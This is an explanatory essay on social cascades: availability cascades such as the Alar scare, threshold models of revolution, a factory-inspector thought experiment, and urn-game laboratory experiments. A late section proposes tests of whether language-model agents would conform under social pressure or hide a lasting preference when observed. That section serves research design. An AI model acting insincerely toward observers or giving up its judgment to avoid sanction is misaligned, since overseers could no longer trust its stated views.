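Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which informational and reputational motives reinforce each other, as in their account of Love Canal. The name comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. As more people express a fear, whether sincerely or not, examples of the danger become easier to recall.

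Another of their cases is a 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. A half-finished study by its manufacturer, Uniroyal, had found more tumours in rodents exposed to high doses of a carcinogen that made up about 1 percent of Alar. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, calculated from these results that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, but shops had taken apples off their shelves by the time it announced the first figure. Apple growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States.

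Parents had reason to take the danger seriously because so many other people did. Politicians and officials had a different reason to go along, since anyone who advised patience risked seeming indifferent to children's lives. If the doubters kept quiet, the public heard less reassurance, so the alarm seemed more justified and doubt became even riskier to express. Kuran and Sunstein argue that in time this changes what people think as well as what they say. A sceptic who hears no other sceptics begins to wonder what she has missed, and people who come to the issue later may never think of the objection.

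Kuran and Sunstein inferred the officials' reticence about Alar from the officials' incentives, so the reputational part of their explanation is plausible but unproven. They also acknowledge that other writers thought the scientific case against Alar was sound.

The two motives can also conflict. When a powerful lobbyist with a record of dishonesty calls a waste dump harmless, people may believe him less but still find it prudent to repeat the claim. When the motives work together, evidence has limited effect, because someone has to be willing to voice it and others to pass it on. At Love Canal, a panel appointed by the state governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects. According to Kuran and Sunstein, its findings had no appreciable influence on later events.

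### What starts and stops a reputational cascade

People can only punish what they can see. If d is the probability that others will find out what a person did, she goes along with an option she dislikes when

d × r × m > c

Suppose r is four times c. If others are certain to find out, she joins any majority larger than 62.5 percent. If they have an even chance of finding out, she needs a majority of more than 75 percent, and if the chance is one in four or less, she never joins. A cascade can therefore start when a sanction becomes harsher, when someone starts recording who did what, or when a misleading report makes one side look more popular. The opposite changes can stop it, unless the margin has already grown wide enough to offset them.

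Evidence about the underlying fact can change only c. A warning that the new warehouse might collapse could make signing intolerable to people who would have put up with a flooded road. But if everyone already knows the facts, repeating them changes none of the four terms.

A long run of agreement also makes a reputational cascade harder for one dissenter to break. One yellow ball could end the urn cascade even after a thousand guesses, but in a group of a thousand who all comply, a single refusal reduces the margin only from 1 to 0.998. The refusal will matter only if some of the others were already very close to refusing, or if they learn from it that the disapproval they feared was imaginary.

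The theory thus requires an observer, a penalty that the agent cares about, and an act that the observer can trace to the agent. The observer may be someone the agent only expects to face later, as with reputational insurance. Neill adds that some people have absorbed a norm so thoroughly that breaking it distresses them even when nobody would know, so they would still comply in secret. People who only want their actions to match those of others would also comply in secret, like someone who buys the same software as her colleagues to exchange files with them. Orzach, following Bernheim, calls this coordination and distinguishes it from conformity, the wish to seem similar to one's peers, which gives a person no reason to comply when nobody can tell what she did.

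## Preference-falsification cascades in theory

Because the warehouse staff signed under pressure, one refusal a year later can undo their agreement. Whether it does depends on how many people must speak out before each of the others will.

### From a hidden want to a threshold

Someone goes along with an option she dislikes when r × m, the weight of others' approval times the majority's margin, exceeds c, her inner cost of pretending. If a share S of the group openly opposes the option and everyone else supports it, the margin is 1 − 2S. As S grows, the margin shrinks, and she speaks out once S reaches

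T = ½ (1 − c/r)

This is her threshold. If c is half of r, she needs 25 percent of the group to speak out first, and if c is a tenth of r, she needs 45 percent. For someone who sincerely likes the option, c is negative because opposing it would misrepresent his view, so his threshold is above 50 percent.

Kuran's 1989 model includes the same two costs but does not specify this simple formula. The reward for joining either side grows with the size of that side, and the inner cost grows with the gap between what a person says and what she wants. The economist Gordon Tullock's earlier theory of revolution left out the inner cost. This is equivalent to setting c to zero in the formula. Everyone then has a threshold of 50 percent, so the whole population would change sides at the same moment. Kuran objected that the Shah's supporters in Iran did not all desert him at once.

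A government can also impose a penalty, k, that is the same however many people dissent. This raises everybody's threshold by k/(2r), and lifting the penalty lowers every threshold by the same amount. Kuran thought that the French and Iranian revolutions began largely in this way. The Shah, hoping to forestall President Carter's human rights campaign, gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians brought before military courts. Reforms like these, though popular, can bring down a government that has survived years of unpopular policies. Alexis de Tocqueville, writing about France, had also thought that a bad government was in most danger when it began to reform.

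### Ten people and two outcomes

Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. His illustration is a society of ten people, whose thresholds are the following percentages of the population:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person opposes the government whatever the others do, so opposition stands at 10 percent. The next two would join only if it reached 20 percent, so nobody else joins.

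Now suppose that one of those two becomes a little more discontented, and her threshold falls to 10. She joins, which brings opposition to 20 percent. The other person with a threshold of 20 then joins, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 30, and so on up to the person with a threshold of 80. Opposition stops at 90 percent because the last person would join only if everyone already had.

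If her threshold then goes back to 20, opposition stays at 90 percent, because she and everybody who needed her to move first already see more opposition than they need. The original ten thresholds are therefore compatible with both 10 percent and 90 percent opposition. Someone who knew all ten could not tell which to expect without knowing what had happened before.

The shift doesn't require a change in anyone's threshold. If the person whose threshold is 70 percent loses his temper and joins the lone dissenter for a day, opposition reaches 20 percent, and the rest follow. A false belief that opposition has reached 20 percent would have the same effect. Kuran considered creating such beliefs one of a revolutionary leader's main tasks. Ayatollah Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations to convince Iranians that the Shah would soon fall, and he made a particular effort to spread the idea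 that the soldiers sympathised with the crowds.

Opposition can also unravel. Suppose that after the uprising, both people with thresholds of 20 become permanently loyal to the old government. Opposition drops to 70 percent, too little for the person who needs 80, so he leaves. Then the one who needs 70 leaves, and so on until only the first dissenter remains. Granovetter called this a reverse bandwagon. Kuran used the possibility to explain why revolutionary governments so often turn on people who took part in the revolution. Some of them joined only because the opposition was already large, and they might desert the new government as readily as they deserted the old one. In Iran, the new regime executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had risked their lives by demonstrating against the Shah.

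### The general condition

Let F(S) be the share of people whose thresholds are at or below S. If people respond to the opposition they saw in the last round, then opposition of S in one round leads to opposition of F(S) in the next. It stops changing when

S = F(S)

In the ten-person society, F(0.1) is 0.1 and F(0.9) is 0.9, so both are resting points. F(0.5) is 0.6, so opposition at 50 percent would grow. A resting point is a stable state if a few extra dissenters bring in fewer people than their own number, because the disturbance dies out. If they bring in more, the resting point is a tipping point, and opposition keeps moving away from it in whichever direction it was pushed.

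The economist Thomas Schelling worked on similar models at about the same time as Granovetter. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling replaced the list of individual thresholds with a smooth curve, and his main finding was that a group may have several resting points. The most familiar such curve is the bell-shaped normal distribution, in which most thresholds lie near the average. People with thresholds below 0 always dissent, and people with thresholds above 1 never do.

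For a large population whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.2, solving S = F(S) gives these results:

| Mean threshold | Quiet state | Tipping point | Open state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | under 0.1% | – | – |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 71% | 97% |
| 0.50 | 0.7% | 50% | 99.3% |
| 0.40 | 3% | 29% | 99.9% |
| 0.36 | 8% | 17% | 99.9% |
| 0.35 | – | – | 99.9% |

Suppose the mean threshold starts at 0.50 and nearly everyone is silent. The government gradually eases its penalties, and by the time the mean has fallen to 0.36, open opposition has risen to 8 percent. When the mean reaches 0.35, the quiet state disappears and opposition climbs to 99.9 percent. If the government then restores the old penalties and brings the mean back to 0.50, opposition falls only to 99.3 percent, an effect called hysteresis. To end the open state, the government would have to push the mean above about 0.645, which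 requires harsher penalties than those it began with.

The limits come from the point where the quiet state and the tipping point merge. There, each extra dissenter brings in exactly one more, so F has a slope of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, this happens 1.175 standard deviations, or 0.235, below the mean. In a normal distribution, 12 percent of people have thresholds below that level. Since S equals F(S), the level itself must be 0.12, so the mean is 0.12 + 0.235 = 0.355. The same calculation above the mean gives 0.88 − 0.235 = 0.645.

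Hysteresis requires thresholds to be fairly similar. The slope of F is never more than about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation, so if the standard deviation is above about 0.4, the slope is below 1 everywhere and there is only one resting point. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.5, lowering the mean from 0.50 to 0.36 raises opposition from 50 to 82 percent, and restoring the mean returns it to 50 percent. The more similar people's thresholds are, the wider the range of means at which both a quiet and an open state exist.

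Weaker social pressure makes thresholds differ more. If people care half as much about approval from either side, r halves in the formula for T, and every threshold's distance from 50 percent doubles. A standard deviation of 0.2 becomes 0.4, and hysteresis disappears. People who want change become more willing to say so, and people who don't become more willing to keep opposing it, so what people say matches what they want more closely.

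Granovetter showed that a change in the spread of thresholds can also set off a cascade. He kept the mean threshold at 25 percent and varied the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2 percentage points, participation rose gradually to 6 percent, then jumped to nearly 100 percent. A slight increase in the differences between people could therefore lead to mass participation, even though the average person was no more willing to act. Granovetter remarked that the change would seem too minor for anyone to think of it as the cause.

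### Why they come as a surprise

In the quiet state, visible opposition is a poor guide to how close a society is to changing. When the mean threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.40, open opposition rises by less than three percentage points, but the tipping point drops from 50 to 29 percent. Kuran proposed a measure of this closeness called revolutionary potential. It is the size of the jump a society could make minus the size of the push needed to start it, each as a share of the largest possible jump. In the table, it rises from 0.49 at a mean of 0.50 to 0.83 at a mean of 0.36. An observer would have to know people's thresholds to calculate it, and people have good reason to hide them.

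Opposition may seem to be under control even after the quiet state has disappeared, because it can grow slowly at first. With a mean threshold of 0.35, opposition takes 13 rounds to grow from 10 to 20 percent, but it has passed 95 percent six rounds later.

Kuran collected examples of well-informed people who failed to see a revolution coming. Early in 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that people of his age would die before Russia had its revolution. A CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Khomeini predicted the Shah's fall in public but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. According to the theory, these people were wrong, despite having reasons to get the answer right, because those who wanted change hid this wish from one another as well as from the police.

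Chance adds to the difficulty. Granovetter imagined a city in which thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, and crowds of 100 form at random. In a crowd with exactly the city's mix of thresholds, everyone would riot. But 37 percent of crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14 percent contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of all crowds therefore end with one rioter or none. Two cities with the same mix of thresholds could have very different histories of rioting just because of who happened to be in each crowd.

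People also sometimes act against their thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated groups whose members made such mistakes about 3 percent of the time, mostly when participation was near their threshold. Thresholds for groups of 100 were drawn from the distribution at which Granovetter had found the jump. Without mistakes, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With mistakes, practically every group reached it within 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined by mistake and restarted the stalled cascade. Individual mistakes thus made the group's outcome more predictable. They made little difference in groups of ten, where there were fewer chances for a mistake to restart the cascade.

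Mistakes also affected groups that had too few instigators to start a cascade. These groups reliably stayed quiet when nobody made mistakes, but mistakes led some of them to what Macy and Evtushenko call spontaneous instigation, in which people who would not normally have gone first set off a cascade. A group that stays quiet after one person's mistake may therefore still cascade when several people make mistakes together.

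Predictions about a cascade can also change its course. If a trusted institute announced that revolutionary potential was high, people might be emboldened to revolt, or the government might act in time to prevent a revolt. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world.

### Why they look inevitable afterwards

After a revolution, people are free to complain, and historians find grievances everywhere. Kuran argued that historians then overestimate how much anyone could have known beforehand, because evidence that fits the revolution becomes easier to recall than evidence against it. He gives the example of Marxist historians who saw strikes as increasing before 1917, although there were far fewer in the decade before the revolution than in the previous one. People also expect a major event to have a major cause, so they look for a shift in the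 economy rather than a ruler's misjudgment or a crowd that happened to gather on the same day as a food queue.

The participants mislead historians too. Someone who joined at 80 percent has a motive to claim that he had always hated the old government, or that he turned against it earlier than he did. Similarly, after ordinary elections, more people claim to have voted for the winner than did. The hidden opposition was real, but these accounts exaggerate it, and they leave out societies with similar grievances that had no revolution. Kuran notes that several countries, including Turkey, Brazil and India, suffered from the economic shocks of the 1970s without having a revolution like Iran's.

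### How much the early followers can see

So far, this section has assumed that everyone knows how large the opposition is. Granovetter also considered what happens when people pay more attention to their friends. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and someone with a threshold of 50 percent knows 20 of the crowd, including 15 of the rioters. If she counts each friend twice, she responds as if 63 of 120 people were rioting, or 52.5 percent, so she joins. In his simulations, ties like these barely changed the outcome for the crowd in which only one person riots. But they usually stopped the other crowd's riot from reaching all 100 people, because that requires each person to see the one before them join.

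Lustick and Miodownik (2020), in *When do institutions suddenly collapse?*, simulated Kuran's theory, varying each citizen's "zone of knowledge", meaning how much she knows about what the whole population is doing. Kuran had not specified his model completely enough to simulate, so they first had to refine it. The refined model produced the pattern he had set out to explain, in which cascades are rare but sweeping.

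How much citizens knew strongly affected how likely a cascade was. This mattered most among the early followers, who are ready to join soon after the first dissenters. Differences in their short-sightedness influenced whether a cascade happened, and how far it went, considerably more than the first movers did. The ten-person society suggests why. Its lone dissenter is active from the start and achieves nothing, and the outcome depends on what the two people with thresholds of 20 believe. Limited sight could make them more or less likely to join. One who sees only five people, including the dissenter, will think that 20 percent are in opposition and join, while one who sees five others but not the dissenter will think that there is no opposition.

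These results come from a simulated population, so they show that Kuran's mechanism can produce rare and sweeping cascades, but not that it produced any particular revolution.

### Thresholds inferred from the outcome

Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complains that a theorist can explain any uprising after the fact, by saying that thresholds were close enough together if it succeeded or that there was a gap if it failed. He makes the same complaint about hidden preferences. Before an uprising, he argues, a nation of people who are pretending looks just like a nation of contented citizens, so hidden preferences can be diagnosed only afterwards. A writer can then easily attribute his own opinions to a silent majority, as Slee thinks Kuran did when he described Americans as privately opposed to affirmative action.

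Granovetter had already conceded part of the point. He wrote that it would be "tautological" to infer people's thresholds from the order in which they acted and then use them to explain that order. He proposed estimating thresholds in one place and predicting the outcome in another. David Dozier had tried this in 1977 with records from 23 Korean villages, which gave the month each woman first used family planning. Dozier worked out how women's thresholds were related to their other characteristics in 18 villages, then used those relationships to predict what happened in the other five.

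When the characteristics accounted for less than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were worse than those from standard methods. When they accounted for more than half, the predictions were much better, and many were almost exactly right. Granovetter advised caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices. Accurate predictions also would not show whether a woman had been waiting for her neighbours' approval or for evidence that contraception was safe.

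Claims about hidden preferences need separate evidence. Comparing anonymous and public answers can reveal pretence before anyone rebels. Kuran answered the complaint about missing data by saying that few people collect data until a theory gives them a use for it, and that a German polling institute had begun to develop methods for measuring the gap between private and public opinion. Communist governments also ran polls, and every issue of Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder that researchers must not show it even to their friends. Slee's objection is therefore strongest against accounts of revolutions for which nobody has such records, but it doesn't show that hidden preferences are unobservable in principle.

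Slee also doubts that there is safety in numbers. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there, and a government can ignore a small protest but not a huge one. Granovetter similarly allowed that a cautious person might join a riot when 50 percent of the group has joined but leave at 90 percent, for fear that such a large riot would bring reprisals. If enough people are like this, participation may rise and fall without settling, and solving S = F(S) no longer predicts where the group will end up.

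### What the model requires

This kind of cascade requires people to have a lasting want that they are not expressing. Kuran treats private preferences as fixed while the cascade runs, but years of pretence may change them. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a teaching summary of his work, describes how a thought that is unthinkable in public can eventually become "unthought". People who never hear that women should have the same education as men may stop wishing for it, or never start. If so, their inner cost c in the formula for T falls to zero, and they have no hidden want that someone else's dissent could lead them to express.

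Discontent alone is not enough to start a revolt. Kuran quotes a Russian revolutionary journal: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry." In his 1989 model, even the most discontented citizen outside the opposition's leadership may prefer to keep quiet if nobody else is protesting. In that case, growing discontent brings the tipping point closer without starting a revolt.

People's thresholds must also differ, and the lowest ones must be close enough together that each person who acts brings in the next. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone is so keen to act that each needs only one other person to go first, but without an instigator they all wait.

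Finally, people must be able to see that others have defected. Granovetter mentions villages where women who adopt family planning keep it secret, for fear of being known as one of the few who use it. Enough women may have adopted it to meet many of their neighbours' thresholds, but the neighbours don't know this, so they don't act. A secret ballot with a published total avoids the problem, because it reveals how many people want a change without exposing any of them.

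In a cascade, earlier defections must also influence later ones. The sociologist Max Weber observed that people who put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain are all responding to the rain, not to each other. Similarly, if a government abolishes the penalty for dissent and everyone speaks out the same morning, there has been no cascade, even if they had been hiding their preferences for years.

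## What each theory predicts about triggers and reversal

The three theories disagree about how one person's act affects the next person, and therefore about what would start a cascade or undo it.

| | Informational | Reputational | Preference-falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others cannot see | Evidence that only one person has | Disagreement with the apparent majority | A want that people have been denying |
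| What one person's act changes for the next | Her belief about a fact | The sanction she expects if she stands apart | How safe it is to reveal what she wants |
| What starts it | A small early lead for one option | A sanction, a new observer or an early show of support | A few bold people, a lighter penalty or news that others want the same |
| What leaves it unmoved | More people making the same choice | Evidence that everyone already has | Evidence about the facts and, often, more discontent |
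| How far it runs | Usually to everyone | To everyone, or only to those who care enough about the majority | To the next stable state |
| What reverses it | Modest public evidence | Secrecy, an end to the sanction or many dissenters at once | A much heavier penalty than before, or a change in what people want |
| What remains once it has run | Private evidence that nobody used | Private disagreement | Little pretence, except among late joiners |

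The entry about discontent has some historical support. Snyder and Tilly, whom Kuran cites, found that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 did not rise and fall with the level of discontent.

### Ten identical votes

Suppose ten factory inspectors vote aloud, in a fixed order, on whether to drop a slow second test they have always run on each part. All ten vote to drop it. Each of the three models can produce this sequence of votes.

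In the informational version, the inspectors want to catch faults but don't know whether the second test finds any that the first one misses. Each has checked a sample of parts, and a sample gives the right answer two times out of three. The first two inspectors' samples suggest that the second test is useless. The other eight samples suggest that it is useful, but those inspectors follow the first two, as the third student in the urn game followed her classmates.

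In the reputational version, the inspectors all know the test is useful and would rather keep it, but the manager wants it gone. As at the warehouse, each visible supporter of the manager's view adds one unit of pressure and each visible opponent removes one. The inspectors' reluctance to go along rises in steps of half a unit, from 0.5 for the first to 5 for the last. The first has heard only the manager, so she faces one unit of pressure. The second faces two, and the last faces ten. They all vote to drop the test, though most would have refused if they had heard only the manager.

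In the preference-falsification version, all ten inspectors have long wanted to drop the test because it is tedious, but each was afraid of looking lazy. The first has just accepted a job elsewhere and no longer minds looking lazy. The second and third each need to hear one other person speak against the test, the fourth and fifth need to hear two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to hear five. By the time each inspector's turn comes, enough others have spoken.

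The minutes of the three meetings would be identical. All three satisfy Neill's only two requirements for a cascade: people choose in sequence and can see earlier choices, and something encourages them to follow. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, warned that many different processes could plausibly generate the outcomes economists usually observe. One person's action might change what another expects, prefers or is able to do, or people might not be influencing one another at all.

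*Innovation Diffusion in Time and Space* (Kandler and Steele, 2009) illustrates the last possibility with two models of how a new product spreads. In one, people copy earlier buyers. In the other, people with unequal incomes buy independently, each when the falling price reaches a level they can afford. Both models produce an S-shaped curve, in which sales start slowly, speed up and level off. The geographic pattern of adoption may not distinguish copying from independent choice either. Hybrid corn caught on first around Iowa and later in more distant states, which could have happened because farmers copied their neighbours or because their circumstances varied with distance from Iowa.

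### Five measures that separate the theories

Manski recommended running controlled experiments and asking people how they perceive their interactions. Suppose the inspectors vote again a month later and all remember how the others voted. The table shows how many would vote to drop the test after each of five measures.

| Measure before the next vote | Informational | Reputational | Preference-falsification |
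|---|---|---|---|
| A sound audit finds the test useful | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The ballot becomes secret | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The firm publishes an honest, anonymous poll of private views | 0 or 10 | 0 or 10 | 10 |
| The sanction ends, then returns | 10, then 10 | 0, then 0 | 10, then 10 |
| New inspectors replace the old ones and read the minutes | 10 | 0 or 10 | Those who want it gone |

Suppose such audits are right 95 percent of the time. In the informational version, the earlier votes put the odds at 4 to 1 that the test is useless. The audit changes them to almost 5 to 1 that it is useful. No single sample can outweigh those odds, so everyone votes to keep the test. In the reputational version, the inspectors already know what the audit shows. It could still make them care more about faults, but even the inspector most reluctant to drop the test would have to become more than twice as reluctant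 before she voted to keep it. Inspectors who find the test tedious would still want to drop it, unless the audit found something alarming enough to change their minds.

Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that weak public evidence released before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it can make the first person's choice less informative to the second. Once an informational cascade has begun, new public evidence no longer has this drawback, and everyone welcomes it.

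In the informational version, a secret ballot changes no votes, because the inspectors remember the last vote and still treat it as evidence. In the reputational version, secrecy makes it safe to vote to keep the test, and all ten inspectors do. After a preference-falsification cascade, secrecy changes nothing because the inspectors already vote as they wish. A secret ballot before that cascade, while all ten were still defending the test in public, would have produced ten votes to drop it. An experimenter who uses a secret ballot should hide the voters' names but not their choices. Hiding the choices too would stop newcomers from learning from one another, so a fall in agreement could result from that or from the removal of social pressure.

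In the informational version, the effect of a poll depends on the question. If the inspectors are asked whether the test is useless, all ten sincerely answer yes, because eight of them have let the first two votes outweigh their own samples, and the result seems to confirm the cascade. If they are asked what their own samples showed, eight report that the test is useful, and everyone then votes to keep it. In the reputational version, the poll shows that all ten would rather keep the test. This ends the pressure if the inspectors were afraid of one another's real opinions, but not if they expect colleagues to criticise dissenters anyway to look loyal.

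A poll can also start a preference-falsification cascade if it reveals enough hidden support to pass the tipping point. In one of Kuran's examples, no poll result could do this, because opposition of any size would fall back to zero.

In the reputational version, ending the sanction lets the inspectors vote to keep the test. When the sanction returns, each inspector sees nine colleagues who voted to keep the test, and their combined pressure outweighs the manager's. He would now need more than 9.5 units of pressure to win back even the mildest opponent, although one unit was enough the first time. The preference-falsification version also shows hysteresis. A penalty that raised every threshold by one person would have prevented that cascade, because nobody would have gone first. Once the cascade has happened, the penalty has to raise thresholds by five before anyone gives way, and then all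 ten do. If people's choices follow the penalty up and down, each person may be responding to the penalty alone, and there need not have been a cascade.

Replacing the inspectors removes the old group's pressure but keeps the record of its choices. In the informational version, the newcomers infer the same 4 to 1 odds from the minutes, so they vote to drop the test whatever their own samples show. In the reputational version, only the manager's pressure remains. The cascade repeats if the mildest newcomer votes first, but if the fiercest votes first, she and the rest refuse. After a preference-falsification cascade, newcomers can see from the minutes that others openly opposed the test, but they don't inherit their predecessors' dislike of it.

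### When the mechanisms mix

Kuran and Sunstein stress that one statement can change both what listeners believe and what they dare to say. If an experienced inspector announces that he has always hated the second test, colleagues who feel the same may find the courage to say so. Others who have nothing against the test may infer that it rarely finds anything. An audit showing that the test does find problems could win back the colleagues who made that inference, but not those who hated the test all along.

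People may also infer a sanction from what others do, even if nobody has ever suffered for defending the test. A newcomer who sees ten identical votes might assume that dissent is dangerous and vote the same way, which gives the next newcomer one more reason to think so. Both newcomers vote to avoid a sanction, but they are in an informational cascade about whether the sanction exists. An audit of the test would not change their votes, but seeing one person dissent unharmed might.

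An experimenter can test for mixed motives by using the audit and the secret ballot separately and together. If the audit changes the result of a secret vote but not of an open one, it has changed people's minds, but pressure keeps them from showing it openly. A secret ballot alone may be too late to reverse the cascade, because some people may already believe what they at first only pretended to believe.

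### What would have to be true of an AI agent

To take part in an informational cascade, an AI agent must treat others' choices as evidence. It should follow accurate predecessors more than unreliable ones and ignore any that it knows chose at random. An experimenter can test whether the agent is ignoring its private evidence by showing it the same record of choices twice, with private evidence that points one way and then the other. In a strict cascade, the agent makes the same choice both times but follows its private evidence when it sees no record. Following the others must also be its best option, which depends partly on how often the agents make the same mistakes when each works alone.

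An agent that follows others for approval could also ignore its own signal. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) therefore examines cases where an agent's private evidence exactly balances the evidence from others. An agent that only wants the right answer has no reason to favour either side, so one that regularly sides with the others may have another motive or may have misjudged how strong the evidence is.

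A reputational cascade requires agents that respond to the prospect of others tracing their choices and holding those choices against them. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test for this. The experimenters told language models that they were voting with 19 others on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. Each model was given a preference for one fruit and heard from others who favoured the other. The experimenters varied whether votes carried names, whether they would affect later evaluations, and whether the group would keep working together, none of which is evidence about which fruit would look better. For comparison, they also varied whether the others had seen the room's walls and lighting.

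The template tests whether an agent will give up a preference its prompt assigned. A cascade also requires each agent's compliance to increase the pressure on the next agent, so an experimenter would need to pass each agent's actual choice to the next.

A preference-falsification cascade requires agents that already have preferences. For a language model, this means at least a lasting tendency to choose one outcome over another across different tasks and wordings, without a prompt telling it to. The model must act against this tendency when it expects others to see, and follow it when it does not. Comparing its behaviour in front of two audiences is not enough to show this, because it may be insincere with both. Kuran and Sunstein, for example, imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to her sceptical advisers and exaggerates it to reporters.

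The agent must then become more likely to reveal its preference when it sees others reveal the same one, and this effect should weaken when there is no sanction. The agents' thresholds for revealing a preference must also differ, as people's must.

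## Laboratory tests of whether informational cascades form and break

Experimenters can create the conditions that the theory of informational cascades assumes in a laboratory. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the urn game with groups of six. The ball each player drew indicated the correct urn two times out of three, and each correct guess earned $2. Cascades formed in most rounds in which the early guesses favoured one urn.

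But people copied less readily than the theory predicts. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues calculated in *Fragility of information cascades* (2010) that participants ignored their own ball 70 percent of the time when they should have. The rate was 64 percent after two identical guesses and 80 percent after five, though in theory the length of the run makes no difference.

Participants departed further from the theory when Anderson and Holt made the two kinds of ball unequally informative. One urn held six balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held five marked "a" and two marked "b". A "b" doubles the odds on the second urn, while an "a" multiplies the odds on the first by only 1.2, so one "b" outweighs three "a"s, and anyone who just counted guesses would get this wrong.

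Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that people were using Bayes' rule. In their experiment, the rule "follow your own signal" explained the choices much better. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, charged participants a small fee for a private signal. In theory, only the first person should pay and everyone else should copy her, but many later participants paid too.

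### How reluctant people are to follow

Whether someone should follow a crowd depends on how its members behave, which may differ from the theory's predictions. In a 2010 meta-study of 13 experiments, Weizsäcker therefore estimated how often participants would have been right if they had gone against their own signal. When going against it would have given them a better chance of being right, they did so only 44 percent of the time.

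Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out a flaw in this method. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told participants the true figure. Using the true figures and 30,683 decisions from a slightly different set of experiments, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that participants followed others 60 percent of the time when they should have, up from Weizsäcker's 44 percent. Participants followed their own signal 92 percent of the time when it was the better guide. On average, they abandoned it only once the crowd had a 61 percent chance of being right, when 50 percent would have been enough. This reluctance cost them little, because in the situations where they should have followed others, they still earned 87 percent of what the best choices would have earned them.

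### A better-informed newcomer

People may hesitate to join a cascade and still not leave it easily. Anderson and Holt tried the remedy that the theory recommends by showing everyone one or two extra balls after the fourth guess. In 13 cases, a participant then had several balls that contradicted the run of guesses, but the run ended in only five.

Thirteen cases are too few to settle the matter, but *Fragility of Information Cascades* (Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2008), an earlier version of the 2010 paper, describes a larger test with 96 students in Strasbourg. In each session, nine students guessed in turn, using balls that indicated the right answer two times out of three. Seven others saw these guesses but drew balls that indicated the right answer four times out of five. Nobody saw the guesses of these seven, so they could not influence the other students.

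A ball that is right four times out of five multiplies the odds by 4, as much as two ordinary balls together. In theory, a cascade is never based on more than two ordinary balls. One urn had a 55 percent chance of being used, which was enough to break ties in favour of the better ball. The seven better-informed students should therefore always have followed their own ball.

In 107 cases, that ball contradicted a cascade, and the students followed the ball in only about a third of them. The rate fell from 65 percent when the majority led by two guesses to 50 percent when it led by three and about 15 percent when it led by five or more.

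In half of the sessions, students also reported how likely they thought each urn was, and were paid under a formula that made honest reports the most profitable. Students who had seen no guesses reported beliefs close to those given by Bayes' rule. But as a run of matching guesses grew longer, students kept growing more confident in it. Under the theory, an onlooker should be 71 percent sure after five guesses for the likelier urn, the same as after one. Someone who treated all five as independent draws would be about 97 percent sure, and the students' beliefs followed this second pattern much more closely. Once one urn led by about three guesses, the better-informed students trusted the crowd more than their own ball. The students were acting on what they thought the evidence showed, since 97 percent of all guesses matched their reported beliefs.

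The students' choices were reasonable. In theory, one guess for the likelier urn is enough to start a cascade, but only 24 percent of ordinary participants with a contrary ball copied such a guess. The rest revealed their ball, so later guesses contained more evidence than the theory allows. According to the 2010 version, the better-informed students were right 78 percent of the time and would have been right 76 percent of the time if they had followed the theory. The prediction that cascades are fragile assumes that people stop contributing evidence as soon as it is rational to do so, but most of these participants kept contributing it.

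### Lines of twenty and forty

Cascades looked far less durable in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, for which Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues tested much longer sequences of participants at two Californian universities. They counted a cascade as starting when one urn led by two informative guesses, and as broken when anyone then chose the other urn.

| Accuracy of each ball | People in line | Lines whose first cascade lasted to the end | Average number of cascades per line | Broken wrong cascades followed by a right one | Broken right cascades followed by a wrong one |
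|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 5 of 116 | 3.5 | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| 5/9 | 40 | 0 of 56 | 7.5 | 11.0% | 6.4% |
| 6/9 | 20 | 12 of 90 | 3.0 | 30.5% | 8.6% |
| 6/9 | 40 | 8 of 60 | 3.7 | 20.0% | 1.3% |

Nearly every cascade broke, but most formed again on the same side. When the side changed, the new cascade was more often right than wrong, and later cascades were right more often than earlier ones. Goeree and colleagues call this self-correction. The correction was slow. Even in the most favourable condition, about seven in ten wrong cascades that broke were followed by another wrong one.

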